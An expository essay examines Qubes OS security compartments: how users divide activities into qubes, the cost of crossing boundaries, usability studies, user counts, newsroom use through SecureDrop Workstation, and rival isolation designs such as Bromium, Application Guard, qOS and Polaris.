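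### Rutkowska's thirteen qubes

Rutkowska (2011), in *Partitioning my digital life into security domains*, described her own division, which she expected most people to find too elaborate:

| Qube | What she used it for |
|---|---|
| work | Work email, reports, contracts and encryption keys |
| work-pub | Work tasks on the web, such as editing the project's wiki |
| work-admin | Managing her company's servers |
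| work-blog | Managing the company's blog |
| qubes-dev | Developing and signing Qubes OS |
| accounting | Invoices |
| work-archives | Old work mail and contracts |
| personal | Private email, calendar and photos |
| very-personal | Encrypted messages to her partner |
| shopping | All online purchases, private and business |
| banking | Her own bank account and her company's |
| vault | Passwords and master keys, with no network |
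| red | Everything else |

She had a different reason for nearly every boundary. She gave invoices their own qube because she trusted those PDFs less than the contracts that known partners sent in signed, encrypted mail. She kept the blog apart from the servers so that an attacker who took over the blogging service, and then her browser, would not also gain access to the servers. Once a year she moved old mail to the archive, which left less for an attacker to steal from the work qube.

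She also left some things together. She had little reason to separate business purchases from private ones without a business credit card, but she would have split the shopping qube if she'd had such a card. She let her mail program remember its password, since an attacker who controlled the program could steal the password the next time she typed it anyway.

Most of her crossings went from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones, such as when she used red to open a link from a work email. Some went the other way, since she might find an interesting page in red and want to send the link to a colleague. In a talk that year, *Thoughts on Client Systems Security* (2011), Rutkowska added the example of copying a cartoon from the web into a confidential report. She called some of these transfers difficult to avoid, although the project advises against them.

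### How finely to divide

*How to organize your qubes*, a 2022 Qubes OS guide, presents three invented users. The developers drew on questionnaires and interviews with real users and on their own experience.

Alice, a freelance programmer, keeps each client's code in a separate qube so that she can't mix up their code or passwords. She would also like separate qubes for building and testing each project, but these use a lot of memory and become cumbersome, so she sometimes builds and tests in the same qube or shares one among several projects.

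Carol, an investor, has a separate qube for each bank and investment firm but one qube for all her credit card accounts. She groups the cards because she has many of them, her country protects customers better against card fraud than against theft from a bank account, and an attacker who got into the card websites generally couldn't spend her money.

Their reasoning amounts to a rough rule. Two qubes, A and B, are worth keeping separate if

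**p_A × V_B + p_B × V_A > n × c + s**

Here p_A is the chance that an attacker breaks into A in a given year, and V_B is the damage they could do with the contents of B. p_B and V_A are the same quantities with A and B swapped. The number of crossings between the qubes each year is n, the cost of each crossing is c, and the standing cost of one more qube is s.

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example puts the yearly chance of a break-in at 2% for her mail qube and 0.2% for her accounts qube. An attacker could do $20,000 of damage with the accounts and $5,000 with the mail. The boundary prevents 0.02 × 20,000 + 0.002 × 5,000 = $410 of expected damage a year. If she makes ten crossings a day on 220 working days, and each takes six seconds, the crossings take about 3.7 hours a year. At $40 an hour, that is $147, which is less than the damage prevented, so the separation is worthwhile.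 If we ignore the standing cost, it stops being worthwhile at about 28 crossings a day.

She can count her crossings, but she has to guess the chance of a break-in. At ten crossings a day, a guess of 0.5% instead of 2% would reverse the answer. The rule also assumes that the boundary holds, but copied files can carry exploits across it, so frequent crossings reduce the protection as well as adding work.

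The guide advises users who want two qubes to share storage to ask why they separated them, since shared files could let one infect the other. Boundaries work best between activities that rarely exchange anything. Rutkowska's archive, for example, protected all her older mail with one transfer a year.

The developers advise users to separate activities when in doubt, because attackers find routes that users overlook. They also warn against too much separation, for instance when a beginner does everything in disposables and keeps losing work. This advice is reasonable, but users can't tell from it how much separation is enough. According to the guide, they should expect to split and merge qubes for a while before settling on an arrangement.

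### People, documents and links that belong in two places

Some activities don't fit any division. Suppose a friend hires the user, then sends an email about both dinner and a contract. If the user reads it in the personal qube, they have to move the contract into the work qube, which is the more trusted of the two in Rutkowska's scheme. If they read it in the work qube and the friend's computer has been compromised, personal attachments such as holiday photos could bring the attack there. The friend could use a separate address for each subject, but the division would then also depend on the friend remembering to use the right one.

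Isolating every program from the others would not solve this. Rutkowska pointed out in her talk that the same mail program may handle both work and personal mail, which somebody still has to separate.

A document's purpose can also change. Private notes may turn into a talk for an employer, with no clear moment when they become work. Moving them early puts private thoughts among the employer's files, while waiting leaves work material in the personal qube, perhaps for months. Notes the user typed are fairly safe to copy, but notes full of pictures from the web carry untrusted data into the work qube.

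Some links in work messages are easier to assign to a qube. Linux Journal's *Secure Desktops with Qubes* describes setting some of the more trusted qubes to open links automatically in the untrusted one, so the user decides once instead of copying each link by hand. This works for a news article. But if the link leads to a shared document that requires the employer's password, the untrusted qube is the wrong place to open it. Rutkowska used her work-pub qube for such sites. A list of known addresses could sort many of these links, but the user would still have to decide where to open new ones.

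### How people manage the division

For *Bodies not templates*, a study of activists and technology, researchers watched people try to decide which activity belonged in which compartment. They interviewed Qubes users and, between 2016 and 2019, observed meetings and workshops at six European sites. *Paper on Qubes*, a thread on the Qubes forum, contains long extracts from the study.

At one workshop, a Qubes volunteer showed how she had divided her life into four identities: public, persistent, pseudonymous and professional. Participants then drew their own charts. They enjoyed making separate spaces and felt "greedy" for more, but some struggled to work out which parts of their lives didn't overlap. One interviewee spent a long time planning his division before installing Qubes, then had trouble using it because he didn't see how to put his data into it.

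The extracts don't show how common such trouble is. In *Qubes Usability Discussion*, another forum thread, a member called unman says he has seen no hard evidence that non-technical people can't use Qubes OS. He thinks they can manage with some initial setup and advice, and that people who are a little technically inclined often find it hardest. This is one person's impression, but it fits the example of Bob, the journalist in the project's guide. A colleague set up his qubes and taught him a few rules, and his work is regular enough that the arrangement rarely changes.

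### Mistakes that defeat the isolation

Even a good division of activities fails if the user types a banking password into the window of a compromised browsing qube. The attacker gets the password even if the hypervisor works perfectly.

Issa, Murray and Ernst (2018), in *In Search of Perfect Users*, state the underlying assumption that whatever the user types always suits the compartment receiving keyboard input. They tested this assumption on the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a hardware-based desktop that, like Qubes OS, marks windows from different compartments with coloured borders. Mathematical proofs that the system keeps its compartments isolated depend on users behaving this way.

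The 21 participants were university students. They watched a training video of two and a half minutes and then spent about ten minutes on eleven tasks, with one public and one private compartment. Each had a dummy Facebook account and written instructions to keep its details out of public programs. The researchers built in two decisions:

1. A game in the public compartment offered a Facebook login. The safe choice was to skip it, which was also easier.
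2. The students had to type a secret code from the account into a notepad document. The public document was already open, so the safe choice, the private one, took more effort.

Nineteen students chose correctly both times. One got both decisions wrong, though a researcher had mistakenly told that student the public login window was the right one. Another got only the second wrong. Both later said they had chosen the correct document, so neither seems to have noticed the mistake.

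This is encouraging, because most of the students took the safer route even when it was more work. But with 21 participants, a 95% confidence interval for the share of people who slip runs from about 1% to 30%. The students had also just heard the rules, and they had only two compartments, already labelled by somebody else. The experiment tested whether people keep to a division for ten minutes. Over a working year, someone who enters ten passwords a day and picks the wrong window once in a thousand times will make about two mistakes.

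No attacker tried to deceive the students in the study by Issa and colleagues. Filyanov, Nas and colleagues (2013), in *On the Usability of Secure GUIs*, had studied very similar indicators with ordinary users and an attacker who did try to deceive them. Issa and colleagues suggest that the lack of deception and the stress on motivation explain why their own result was more encouraging. The conditions of both studies apply to Qubes OS users, since most of their windows are genuine but an attacker may one day imitate a login page.

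Other mistakes involve devices. Marczykowska-Górecka, in *Security vs Usability*, reports that users attach suspicious USB sticks to the wrong qube, or attach a device to another qube when they meant to detach it. She also describes users gradually merging activities they meant to keep apart. Because USB devices are already available in the USB qube, users are tempted to work there, and may end up opening files from unknown sticks or visiting social media in it. Each step saves a little effort, but a user who keeps going this way eventually does everything in a single qube again.

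### The false dilemma

Marczykowska-Górecka has a degree in psychology and has worked on Qubes OS since 2017. She rejects the idea that a system must be either secure or usable. When she proposed making Qubes OS easier to use, expert users objected because they expected large icons and important functions hidden behind many clicks. She answers that experts also get tired and make mistakes, and that a system that is secure only for perfect users isn't very secure. She wants the secure way of doing something to also be the most convenient.

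Her redesign of the device menu puts more visual distance between the options, so users are less likely to click the wrong one. This should improve both security and usability, but she doesn't report how often users made this mistake before or after the redesign.

In her slides for *Bad UX is Bad Security*, Marczykowska-Górecka notes that people get used to the extra clipboard step for copying text between compartments until it is nearly as automatic as ordinary copying. The step then bothers them less, but they also think less about where the text is going. She therefore adds policies, which can block a forbidden transfer even when the user isn't paying attention.

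Release 4.2 made several such improvements. The old application menu was unwieldy because every qube has its own browser, terminal and file manager. According to Brockmeier, the new menu lists application qubes, templates and service qubes separately, and users can collect favourite programs from different qubes in one place. He still found it busy compared with an ordinary desktop. Nina Eleanor Alter, who worked on the new settings program, had two groups in mind: non-technical people at high risk, and technical people without time to read documentation. The program for creating qubes also gained more options and short explanations, though 4.2.0 still had the old version in its menu under a different name.

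Ura Design's *Qubes OS Usability Audit* addressed the interface's appearance, with journalists as its main example of people who need the protection but lack technical expertise. It found that the colours identifying the qubes had too little contrast, which made text hard to read. Ura proposed a new palette and icons, rewrote the settings text and redesigned the settings page. Clearer colours should help people notice which qube they are typing in, but the audit gives no results from user tests.

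Qubes OS's *Usability & UX* tells the project's developers not to require extensive configuration before people can begin. The default qubes for work, personal and untrusted activities help with this by giving beginners a usable division on the first day, but a journalist must still decide whether to keep two sources in separate qubes.

Marczykowska-Górecka is right about menus, colours and misplaced clicks. In these cases the user already knows what should happen, and a better interface makes that outcome more likely. Her argument is weaker when the user has to decide where to put a boundary. If Alice merges two clients' qubes, she has fewer boundaries to cross but loses the protection between those clients, however good the menus are.

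Users can delegate part of this choice. Rutkowska expected qualified IT staff to configure Qubes desktops, and a forum member in *Paper on Qubes* proposed a setup program that would ask questions and build a suitable set of qubes. Either could work well for a job with predictable tasks. But the user still has to supply the answers, because only the user can say how bad it would be if particular files leaked. The user also has to decide again when an email about both dinner and a contract arrives six months later.

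## Who uses Qubes OS, and whether friction explains the small numbers

Few people use Qubes OS. In February 2024, Brockmeier wrote that the Qubes project counted its users in the tens of thousands, while popular Linux distributions such as Fedora and Ubuntu had millions. Around early 2019, a poster in *Whonix user base size*, a thread on the Whonix project's forum, described Qubes OS as "pushing 25K".

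Brockmeier suspected that more people need Qubes OS than use it, because people tend to avoid security tools that are too hard to use. The project's own design guide gives a similar warning about complicated software. This common view is plausible, but neither source tests it. Other things could also keep people away, and the number of users is uncertain.

### How the project counts its users

By January 2016, the Qubes OS developers had started counting users to learn which releases people were running and to have figures to show funders. They said they had rejected voluntary reporting because they expected most people to leave it off. Instead, they counted the IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, in their update server's logs.

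The method is still much the same. According to Qubes OS's *Statistics*, the project counts the unique IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter kind, that connect to its update servers each month. It handles Tor separately because Tor hides users' own addresses and sends their traffic through shared exit nodes. An earlier version of Qubes OS's *Statistics* explains that the project once counted each exit node as one user, which gave too low a number. It now uses this formula:

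**Tor users = Tor requests × (other users ÷ other requests)**

Suppose 30,000 ordinary addresses make 600,000 requests in a month, or 20 each. If another 200,000 requests arrive through Tor, the formula gives 10,000 Tor users and a total of 40,000. But this estimate depends on Tor users making as many requests as everyone else. If they made 40 each, the number of Tor users would be 5,000 and the total would be 35,000.

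Counting IP addresses can make the number of users look too high or too low. The developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android with extra security, refuse to measure their users this way, pointing out that many people share an address through a VPN or their internet provider, while others move between several. Someone who updates a Qubes laptop at home, at work and in a hotel may count as three users, and a couple who share a home connection count as one.

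The Qubes figure also leaves out people whose systems are set to download updates directly from a mirror, and presumably anyone who doesn't check for updates that month. It includes people who install the system and give up within a week. The true number could be well above or below the estimate, but these errors are very unlikely to make millions of users look like tens of thousands.

### Who answers the surveys

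More than 2,100 people answered a Qubes OS user survey in November 2020 (*Qubes survey results*, 2020). Of these, 54% had Qubes OS installed and 22% planned to install it. About 60% were IT professionals of some kind, 19% were academics and 16% were activists. Only 1% said they preferred not to use computers unless they had to.

The survey's respondents chose to take part, and the project warns that they may differ from the people the survey didn't reach. Someone who gave up on Qubes OS years earlier probably never saw it.

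The Qubes OS project also asked people which operating system they found most comfortable. Linux got 48%, while Qubes OS and Windows got about 21% each. Since 54% had Qubes OS installed, at least three in five of those people must have found another system more comfortable or given no preference. Discomfort evidently doesn't stop everyone from installing Qubes OS.

A newer survey closed on 13 July 2026. Qubes OS's *Last chance to take the 2026 user survey!* (2026) invited people who had never installed the system as well as long-time users, so the answers may better explain what keeps people away. The project had apparently not published any results as of early October.

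Surveys may also miss people at high risk. In the Qubes forum thread *How is the SecureDrop Workstation doing?*, one member recalled a talk by someone from the security hardware company Nitrokey who seemed to have advised such people. The member was sure that many of them already use Qubes OS but can't or don't want to say so. This account is second-hand, but the use of Qubes OS in newsrooms is documented.

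### Opening leaked files in a newsroom

A journalist who receives a file through SecureDrop usually doesn't know who sent it, and it may contain an exploit. The older procedure keeps such files away from the newsroom's network by using separate computers. McMahon (2024), in *When security matters*, describes three of them at the Guardian, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. On a computer running Tails, a security-focused operating system, download the encrypted submission from the SecureDrop server.
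2. Copy it to an encrypted USB drive.
3. Carry the drive to a second computer that never goes online, then decrypt and read the submission there.
4. Use a third computer, which is online, to email encrypted messages to the journalists concerned.

McMahon says that moving messages between these machines takes "a lot of carefully managed USB sticks, time and patience".

SecureDrop Workstation replaces the first two computers with one that runs Qubes OS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, the US nonprofit that develops SecureDrop, describes the change in its *SecureDrop Workstation Introduction*. An offline qube takes the place of the offline computer. The software downloads and decrypts messages in the background, and the journalist reads them in a program that looks like an ordinary chat application. The messages still cross a boundary, but the journalist no longer moves them by hand. However,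 the newsroom loses the physical gap between the machines and has to trust the hypervisor to keep the qubes separate.

The Guardian's engineers wanted several of these workstations with extra tools. They set up an offline, disposable qube with office software and Dangerzone, which converts risky documents into safe PDFs. They also worked out how to add a command to the file manager's right-click menu so that users wouldn't need a terminal. McMahon's team had years of experience configuring cloud servers but still found Qubes OS "a sharp learning curve". After he published his instructions, a reader from the Qubes community pointed out problems and suggested improvements.

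So the engineers did much of the setup that a private user would have to do alone. McMahon doesn't report how well the resulting system worked for the journalists.

The workstation took years to reach general use. The foundation and the Qubes project announced a partnership in May 2018 (Wong, 2018, *Partnering with the Freedom of the Press Foundation*). A small number of newsrooms were testing the workstation in 2020, and it became generally available in 2024, after the developers had acted on journalists' feedback.

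The fixes since then suggest what bothered newsrooms. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025), the developers made thousands more printer models usable and removed the need to verify signing keys by hand during installation. They also removed Whonix, which had regularly caused trouble during updates. None of these changes concerns the clipboard or the choice of qubes.

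The team began rewriting the journalists' application in July 2025. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming* announced in 2026 that the new version would come out within weeks and that a security firm had audited it. Journalists will be able to search messages and resume interrupted downloads. The developers are now working on built-in document conversion with Dangerzone and export to the messaging app Signal, which would make it easier to get material out of the workstation.

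The foundation credits the old application with saving "countless journalist hours". Mickael E., in *The SecureDrop Journalist Workstation*, called the system significantly faster and easier than separate computers, but he was its lead developer. Neither gives timings, but the claim about speed is easy to believe, because carrying a USB drive to another computer takes longer than clicking on a message.

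Qubes OS made it easier for these newsrooms to cross boundaries they already had, whereas someone who moves to it from an ordinary laptop gets new boundaries to cross. Whether people find the same crossing a relief or a nuisance depends a good deal on how they worked before.

### Why a few seconds could matter

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it would take more of their time than the attacks do. He imagined an attack that hits 1% of users each year, with each victim losing ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so any precaution that takes more than about one second a day uses more time than it can save.

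The bookkeeper's crossings took 225 seconds in an hour of invoices. If she does one such hour on each of 220 working days, they take 13.75 hours a year. Suppose she has a 1% yearly chance of a break-in and Qubes OS would prevent all the damage. Qubes OS would then save her time on average only if a break-in would lose her more than 1,375 hours, or about 34 full working weeks. With a 20% chance, the threshold falls to about 69 hours.

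This could explain why an investigative journalist accepts Qubes OS and most other people don't. But people can't look up their own chance of a break-in, and those who have never noticed an attack may guess too low. The calculation also leaves out harm to others. A journalist whose source could go to prison would hardly measure that harm in hours of lost work.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the burdens of compliance against its benefits and will put only limited effort into their employer's security. Once the effort of following rules adds up to that limit, employees are much less likely to comply with the next one.

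If the same is true of Qubes users, four extra seconds for copying text could matter when repeated, even though nobody would mind them once. By the twelfth copy in an hour, a user might also have waited for five disposables and transferred several files. The user might then start reading attachments in the mail qube, or merge two qubes, as Marczykowska-Górecka has seen people do.

The employees, however, had to follow rules set by others, while most Qubes users presumably chose the system themselves. The budget therefore explains why a user starts skipping precautions better than it explains why somebody never installs Qubes OS. Herley's argument covers both, but a person who has never tried the system can only guess how much time it would take.

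### Testing the rival explanations

If one cause accounted for most of the gap between Qubes OS and other Linux distributions, it should leave particular traces:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Crossing costs | Most people who install Qubes OS leave, and they blame copying and waiting |
| Incompatible hardware | People want the system but can't get it to run |
| Few preinstalled computers | Other systems that people install themselves also stay small |
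| Reluctance to change operating system | Other Linux distributions also stay small |
| Weak graphics | Gamers and video editors leave, while office workers stay |
| A benefit that people can't see | People who feel targeted adopt it despite the inconvenience, and few others do |

The lack of preinstallation and people's reluctance to change systems are the easiest explanations to judge, because they also apply to Fedora and Ubuntu. Most people who use those distributions had to give up Windows or macOS, and many installed the new system themselves, yet both have millions of users. These obstacles help explain why desktop Linux has far fewer users than Windows, but not why Qubes OS has far fewer than Fedora.

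Hardware is the explanation with the best direct evidence, since many respondents to the 2020 survey complained about compatibility. But the project didn't publish the percentage who did, or say how often people named other reasons. Even if many people mention compatibility, it isn't necessarily what stops most of them from using Qubes.

GrapheneOS has long run only on Google's Pixel phones, yet its developers estimate that it has more than 200,000 users, based on how many devices download a new update within days. So a short list of supported devices doesn't necessarily keep a security project tiny, at least when people can easily buy a supported device.

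The GrapheneOS developers also say their system is much easier to install and use than Qubes OS, which fits the friction explanation. But they give other reasons for its popularity. More people already know they want it, and it runs the vast majority of phone apps, whereas many people want Windows programs and games on a laptop. The developers made these claims while defending their own numbers against a sceptic. The comparison supports friction, missing software and weak graphics as explanations, but it doesn't show which matters most.

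There is even less evidence about graphics alone, since nobody seems to have counted the people who left Qubes because games or video calls worked poorly.

The invisible-benefit explanation fits what little we know about the users. Many survey respondents had learned about Qubes OS from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor who revealed mass surveillance, and activists made up a sizeable minority. One person interviewed for *Bodies not templates* said that Qubes lets people create spaces where they can "undress from the armor". Someone who has never felt the need to be guarded would get little from such a space. But most respondents worked in IT, and IT professionals are best able to cope with difficult software, so the survey results would look much the same if friction had driven everyone else away.

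*The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021) comes closer to separating motivation from ease of use. It surveyed activists who had learned to encrypt their email with PGP, the notoriously awkward standard that GPG implements. The survey recorded how easy they found the software and whether they belonged to a community that used secure communication tools. More than half still encrypted their email months or years after their training, and ease of use alone did not explain who continued. This suggests that motivated people will tolerate a lot of friction. However, the participants had chosen to attend the training, and they differed so little in their confidence with computers that the researchers couldn't test whether confidence mattered.

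The friction of crossing boundaries has a weakness as an explanation, because people don't encounter it until they are running Qubes OS. If the project would have ten times as many users had everyone who installed it stayed, then nine out of ten must have left. In the 2020 survey, 24% of respondents neither had Qubes OS installed nor said they planned to install it. Even if all of them had tried it and left, they would be 24 of the 78 people in every 100 respondents who had tried it, or about 31%. The real share is probably higher, since the survey was likely to miss people who had lost interest. But for this friction to explain most of the gap by driving users away, nearly everyone who tried the system would have to leave because of it.

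They could still discourage people in advance. Someone who reads in a review that Qubes OS is cumbersome may never download it, and so wouldn't appear in the user count and probably wouldn't answer a survey about Qubes either.

No published study appears to isolate the effort of crossing boundaries as the cause of Qubes OS's small following. The evidence shows that crossings take effort and that some people tolerate it, but not how many others it drives away. Hardware trouble is a better-documented reason for leaving, and the lack of a visible benefit seems at least as likely as friction to keep people from starting.

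Researchers could settle part of the question by giving new users identical laptops with Qubes OS already installed, half of them set up with preloaded disposables and policies that remove most of the dialogs. If many more people in that half were still using the system six months later, the friction of crossing boundaries would be an important reason people leave. The project's monthly count can't be used to test this, because it would be the same whether 30,000 people stayed or 10,000 of them left and were replaced by 10,000 others.

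## Desktops that tried to hide the boundary from the user

Preloaded disposables and policies spare Qubes users some of the work of crossing between compartments. Other developers have gone further and tried to build compartments that users would hardly notice. Their systems help show how much of the friction comes from separation itself and how much from making users operate it.

Software could decide which of the bookkeeper's attachments to open in a disposable virtual machine, and better engineering could shorten the wait. But the protection comes from keeping the program that opens them away from her other files, so no design can remove that restriction and still keep her safe.

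### A virtual machine for each click

Bromium, a security company co-founded by Ian Pratt, the principal architect of Xen, ran every risky task in its own small virtual machine, or micro-VM. When someone opened a web page or an email attachment, the software created a micro-VM for it, then destroyed the micro-VM when they moved on. At the launch, chief executive Gaurav Banga told Dark Reading that all this was invisible to the user (*Bromium announces micro-VM technology that protects the OS*).

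Pratt gave SiliconANGLE (2020) the example of a Word attachment. When the user clicks on it, Bromium's software opens it in a virtual machine that contains only what the task needs. This is much like a Qubes disposable, except that Bromium's users don't have to ask for the virtual machine. According to SiliconANGLE's *HP's new security software turns every browser tab into an isolated sandbox* (2017), Bromium's software derives from Xen, which Qubes also uses.

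Micro-VMs share one read-only copy of Windows, because they would start slowly if each needed its own. A task that changes something gets a private copy of just that part. Network Computing's *Bromium Unveils MicroVMs for Endpoint Security* describes a company demonstration in which a link redirected the browser eight times. The software created and destroyed a micro-VM for each redirect "with no discernible delay". This is weaker evidence than a benchmark, but if the bookkeeper's disposables opened that quickly, her crossings would take about 120 seconds an hour instead of 225.

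She also wouldn't have to remember which files were risky. According to Silicon UK's *Bromium Proposes Virtualising Every Task To Solve Broken Endpoint Security*, an infected document saved to disk opens in a micro-VM again when reopened. The early product ran only on Intel computers with Windows 7 and cost $150 per laptop before discounts.

HP began building the technology into its business laptops in February 2017 under the name Sure Click. Crosby (2017), in *HP and Bromium*, called this a first step towards security that is "built-in rather than bolted on". Unlike most Qubes users, buyers of these laptops didn't have to search for compatible hardware or change operating system. HP bought Bromium in 2019. *HP buys Bromium to apply virtualisation security to its PCs* (TechCentral.ie, 2019) reports that by then the software isolated each browser tab and any downloaded file not marked as trusted.

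HP advertises that customers have opened more than five billion attachments, web pages and downloads with no reported breaches. Most of those items were presumably harmless, and any undetected breaches would go unreported. Still, the figure suggests that many people work in virtual machines without creating one themselves.

### Application Guard refused most crossings

Microsoft (2016) announced Application Guard for its Edge browser on 27 September 2016 and later offered a version for Office. Application Guard opened untrusted websites and documents in a container, a small virtual machine that ran on the Hyper-V hypervisor. In a company, an administrator listed the trusted sites and network addresses, and Edge automatically opened every other site in the container when an employee typed an address or clicked a link.

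This left the administrator to draw the boundary, and one mistake could affect every user. In Microsoft's instructions, two dots before the company's domain name made Edge trust that domain's subdomains. A single dot made Edge trust any address ending in the same letters, including one an attacker had created by putting "spearphishing" in front of the company's name.

Microsoft's default settings for the browser also blocked most ways of getting anything in or out of the container:

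| Action | Default | What an administrator could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Off | Copying in either direction or both |
| Printing | Off | PDF or XPS files, local printers, or network printers already in use |
| Saving downloads on the computer | Off | Saving them |
| Keeping cookies and favourites between sessions | Off | Keeping them |
| Using the camera and microphone | Off | Using them |

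Suppose the bookkeeper finds an invoice number on a supplier's website. On Qubes OS, copying it to her accounts takes a few extra seconds. Application Guard opens the site in a compartment for her, but it blocks the copy by default, so she would have to retype the number or ask the administrator to change a setting.

The Office version was less strict. According to Microsoft, people could read, edit, print and save a document without leaving the container. But petervanderwoude.nl's *Deploying Microsoft Defender Application Guard for Office* notes that Word in the container could not identify the user or open rights-protected documents. Add-ins and macros did not work either, which would rule out many of the spreadsheets offices depend on.

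Application Guard also needed considerable hardware. For the Edge version, Microsoft required a 64-bit processor with four cores and virtualization features, 8 GB of memory (more than the minimum for Qubes OS) and 5 GB of free disk space. Microsoft's *Application Guard for Office for admins* listed 10 GB of disk space.

Microsoft deprecated Application Guard for Office in November 2023, according to Neowin's *Every Windows 10 and 11 feature Microsoft deprecated in 2023*. It deprecated the Edge version in December, and BetaNews' *Microsoft announces deprecation of Defender Application Guard for Edge and legacy console* (2023) quoted the company's notice that it would no longer update the product. Windows 11 has not included Application Guard since version 24H2. Microsoft (2025) scheduled its removal from Office in stages from February 2026 to July 2027. Files that used to open in the container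 now open in Protected View, a restricted reading mode.

Microsoft said that removing Application Guard from Office coincided with the end of support for an older version of Windows and would help "streamline the security experience for users". It advised companies to use rules that block risky behaviour in Office files and to allow only trusted programs to run. None of this shows how many people used Application Guard or whether they disliked it. The missing functions may have driven customers away, or Microsoft may have decided that it wasn't worth maintaining.

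### qOS let programs keep the user's files

Bromium isolated a browser and certain types of file. *Rescuing the End-user systems from Vulnerable Applications using Virtualization Techniques* (Trivedi, Gurjar and colleagues, 2022) describes qOS, a Linux prototype designed to isolate any program without the user noticing. qOS runs all untrusted programs in one hidden virtual machine.

A security expert first sorts the installed programs into safe and unsafe. When the user starts an unsafe program, such as the mail client, qOS runs it in the virtual machine but shows its window on the ordinary desktop. The program also opens and saves files in the user's ordinary folders. qOS labels every file the program writes, and programs outside the virtual machine can't open files with that label. So when the user double-clicks a PDF that came by email, the viewer starts inside the virtual machine, but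 when the user opens their own PDFs, the same viewer runs outside it.

Trivedi and colleagues used scripts to press keys and move the mouse in a mail client, a browser, a PDF viewer and a text editor. They compared the processor time with three other setups:

- The same programs ran directly on the computer, without a virtual machine.
- A virtual machine showed its whole desktop through VNC, a remote-desktop system.
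- A virtual machine sent individual windows to the desktop through X forwarding, a standard Linux method.

Both virtual machines in these comparisons reached the user's files through a network file system.

For email, the remote desktop used between four and more than six times as much processor time as running the program directly. For the text editor, it used up to 15 times as much as the other setups. Trivedi and colleagues claim that qOS improves display performance by more than 15 times over remote desktops, but the nearest measurement they report is this difference in processor time, which doesn't mean that windows appeared 15 times faster.

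X forwarding was a much stronger competitor, and the researchers found no clear winner between it and qOS. X forwarding used about five times as much processor time as qOS for scrolling through a PDF, but qOS used about 1.25 times as much for sending an email. For large downloads, qOS needed little extra memory, whereas the X forwarding setup used almost twice as much because both the virtual machine and the host kept copies of the data.

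Composing and sending one email took 25,787 messages between the virtual machine and the host. Small test messages took about 24 microseconds each, so at that speed the whole exchange would take 0.6 seconds. The bookkeeper's 24 crossings took her nearly four minutes. Software can make thousands of crossings for each one a person makes by hand without burdening the user, as long as it doesn't stop to prompt them.

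Programs also started quickly. The PDF viewer took about 10 milliseconds in the faster of the two qOS modes and 57 in the other. The researchers measured this by giving each program an invalid command so that it quit almost at once, so the times leave out most of what a user waits for. The virtual machine was also already running. Qubes OS has to create a new one for each disposable, but this keeps a suspicious attachment away from the browser and the mail.

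The more serious weakness is that the hidden virtual machine can reach any file the user can. If an infected PDF takes over the viewer, the attacker can read the documents folder and damage the files in it. The network card also belongs to this virtual machine, so the attacker could presumably send the documents out. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some security for a more natural experience. They describe that experience as very good, but they didn't test the system on users.

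### Polaris made choosing a file grant access to it

Polaris, which HP Labs researchers developed for Windows XP, ran each protected program in a restricted Windows account rather than a virtual machine. The account couldn't read the user's documents, and Polaris gave the program only the files the user chose to work on.

It did this with a powerbox, a trusted file chooser that can see all the user's files. Suppose the bookkeeper has an invoice open in a protected copy of Excel and needs a price list as well:

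1. She clicks Open in Excel.
2. Polaris detects the file dialog and replaces it with the powerbox, which runs outside Excel.
3. She picks the price list.
4. Polaris makes that one file available to Excel.

She does what she would do on an ordinary computer. A system with a separate permission step would then ask her to let Excel open the price list, and she would agree because she had just picked it. With the powerbox, picking the file also grants the permission, much as pressing the clipboard shortcuts does on Qubes OS. A virus in Excel still can't open her tax return, because she never picked it.

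This worked only if the virus couldn't do the picking itself. Windows let any program send fake clicks and key presses to other programs' windows, so a virus could in principle have controlled a program with more rights. The June 2006 beta blocked this, but at first it also stopped people from copying text out of protected programs, and the developers had to find a workaround.

About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard, and some outside it, had been using the earlier version since June 2005. According to the developers, most hardly noticed it, and one executive worked with it for several days before anybody told him it was there. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is hard to imagine the same thing happening with Qubes OS.

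Polaris had trouble when a program needed files that the user hadn't picked, such as a spreadsheet that took figures from other spreadsheets. Many 3D games and the encryption program PGP wouldn't run under it. Users could open a file without protection when something failed, but a virus in that file then had all the user's rights. The beta also didn't restrict network access, so a virus could send out whichever document was open. Polaris depended on Windows to keep the accounts apart, which is the kind of trust that Rutkowska and Wojtczuk wanted to avoid. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard had no plans to turn Polaris into a product.

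### Government workstations kept the boundary visible

Military and intelligence staff often use compartments because the rules require it. Someone who writes secret reports and also needs the public internet may have two computers on separate networks. A KVM switch lets the two computers share one keyboard, mouse and screen, but Trustworthy Systems' *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* points out that the switch can't show windows from both networks at the same time.

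The US Air Force Research Laboratory's SecureView runs separate environments as virtual machines on one computer and combines their windows in software. The patent *Cross domain desktop compositor* (2020) groups it with Qubes OS and objects that such systems rely on hardware that may have faults and on too much software for anyone to prove safe. The inventors were promoting a rival design, but the many Xen and processor flaws that affected Qubes OS support their point.

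Issa and colleagues later tested students on that rival, a hardware-based desktop. *The Cross Domain Desktop Compositor* (Beaumont, McCarthy and Murray, 2016) describes the device behind it, which combines only the video output of computers that stay physically separate. According to a fact sheet from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, also titled *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, each computer treats the device as its monitor and encodes the positions of its windows in the video signal. The device places the windows on one screen, adds the coloured borders, and sends typing and mouse movements only to the computer whose window is in use. The display cables carry data one way, so one computer can't use them to reach another.

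People can therefore read a public website beside a secret report without changing screens, but moving text between the two is still controlled. In Computerworld's *Data61 plans to commercialise secure Cross-Domain Desktop Compositor*, Murray said the device supported "controlled cut-and-paste between separate networks". The developers also planned to let users review each transfer on screen and to keep a log that nobody could bypass.

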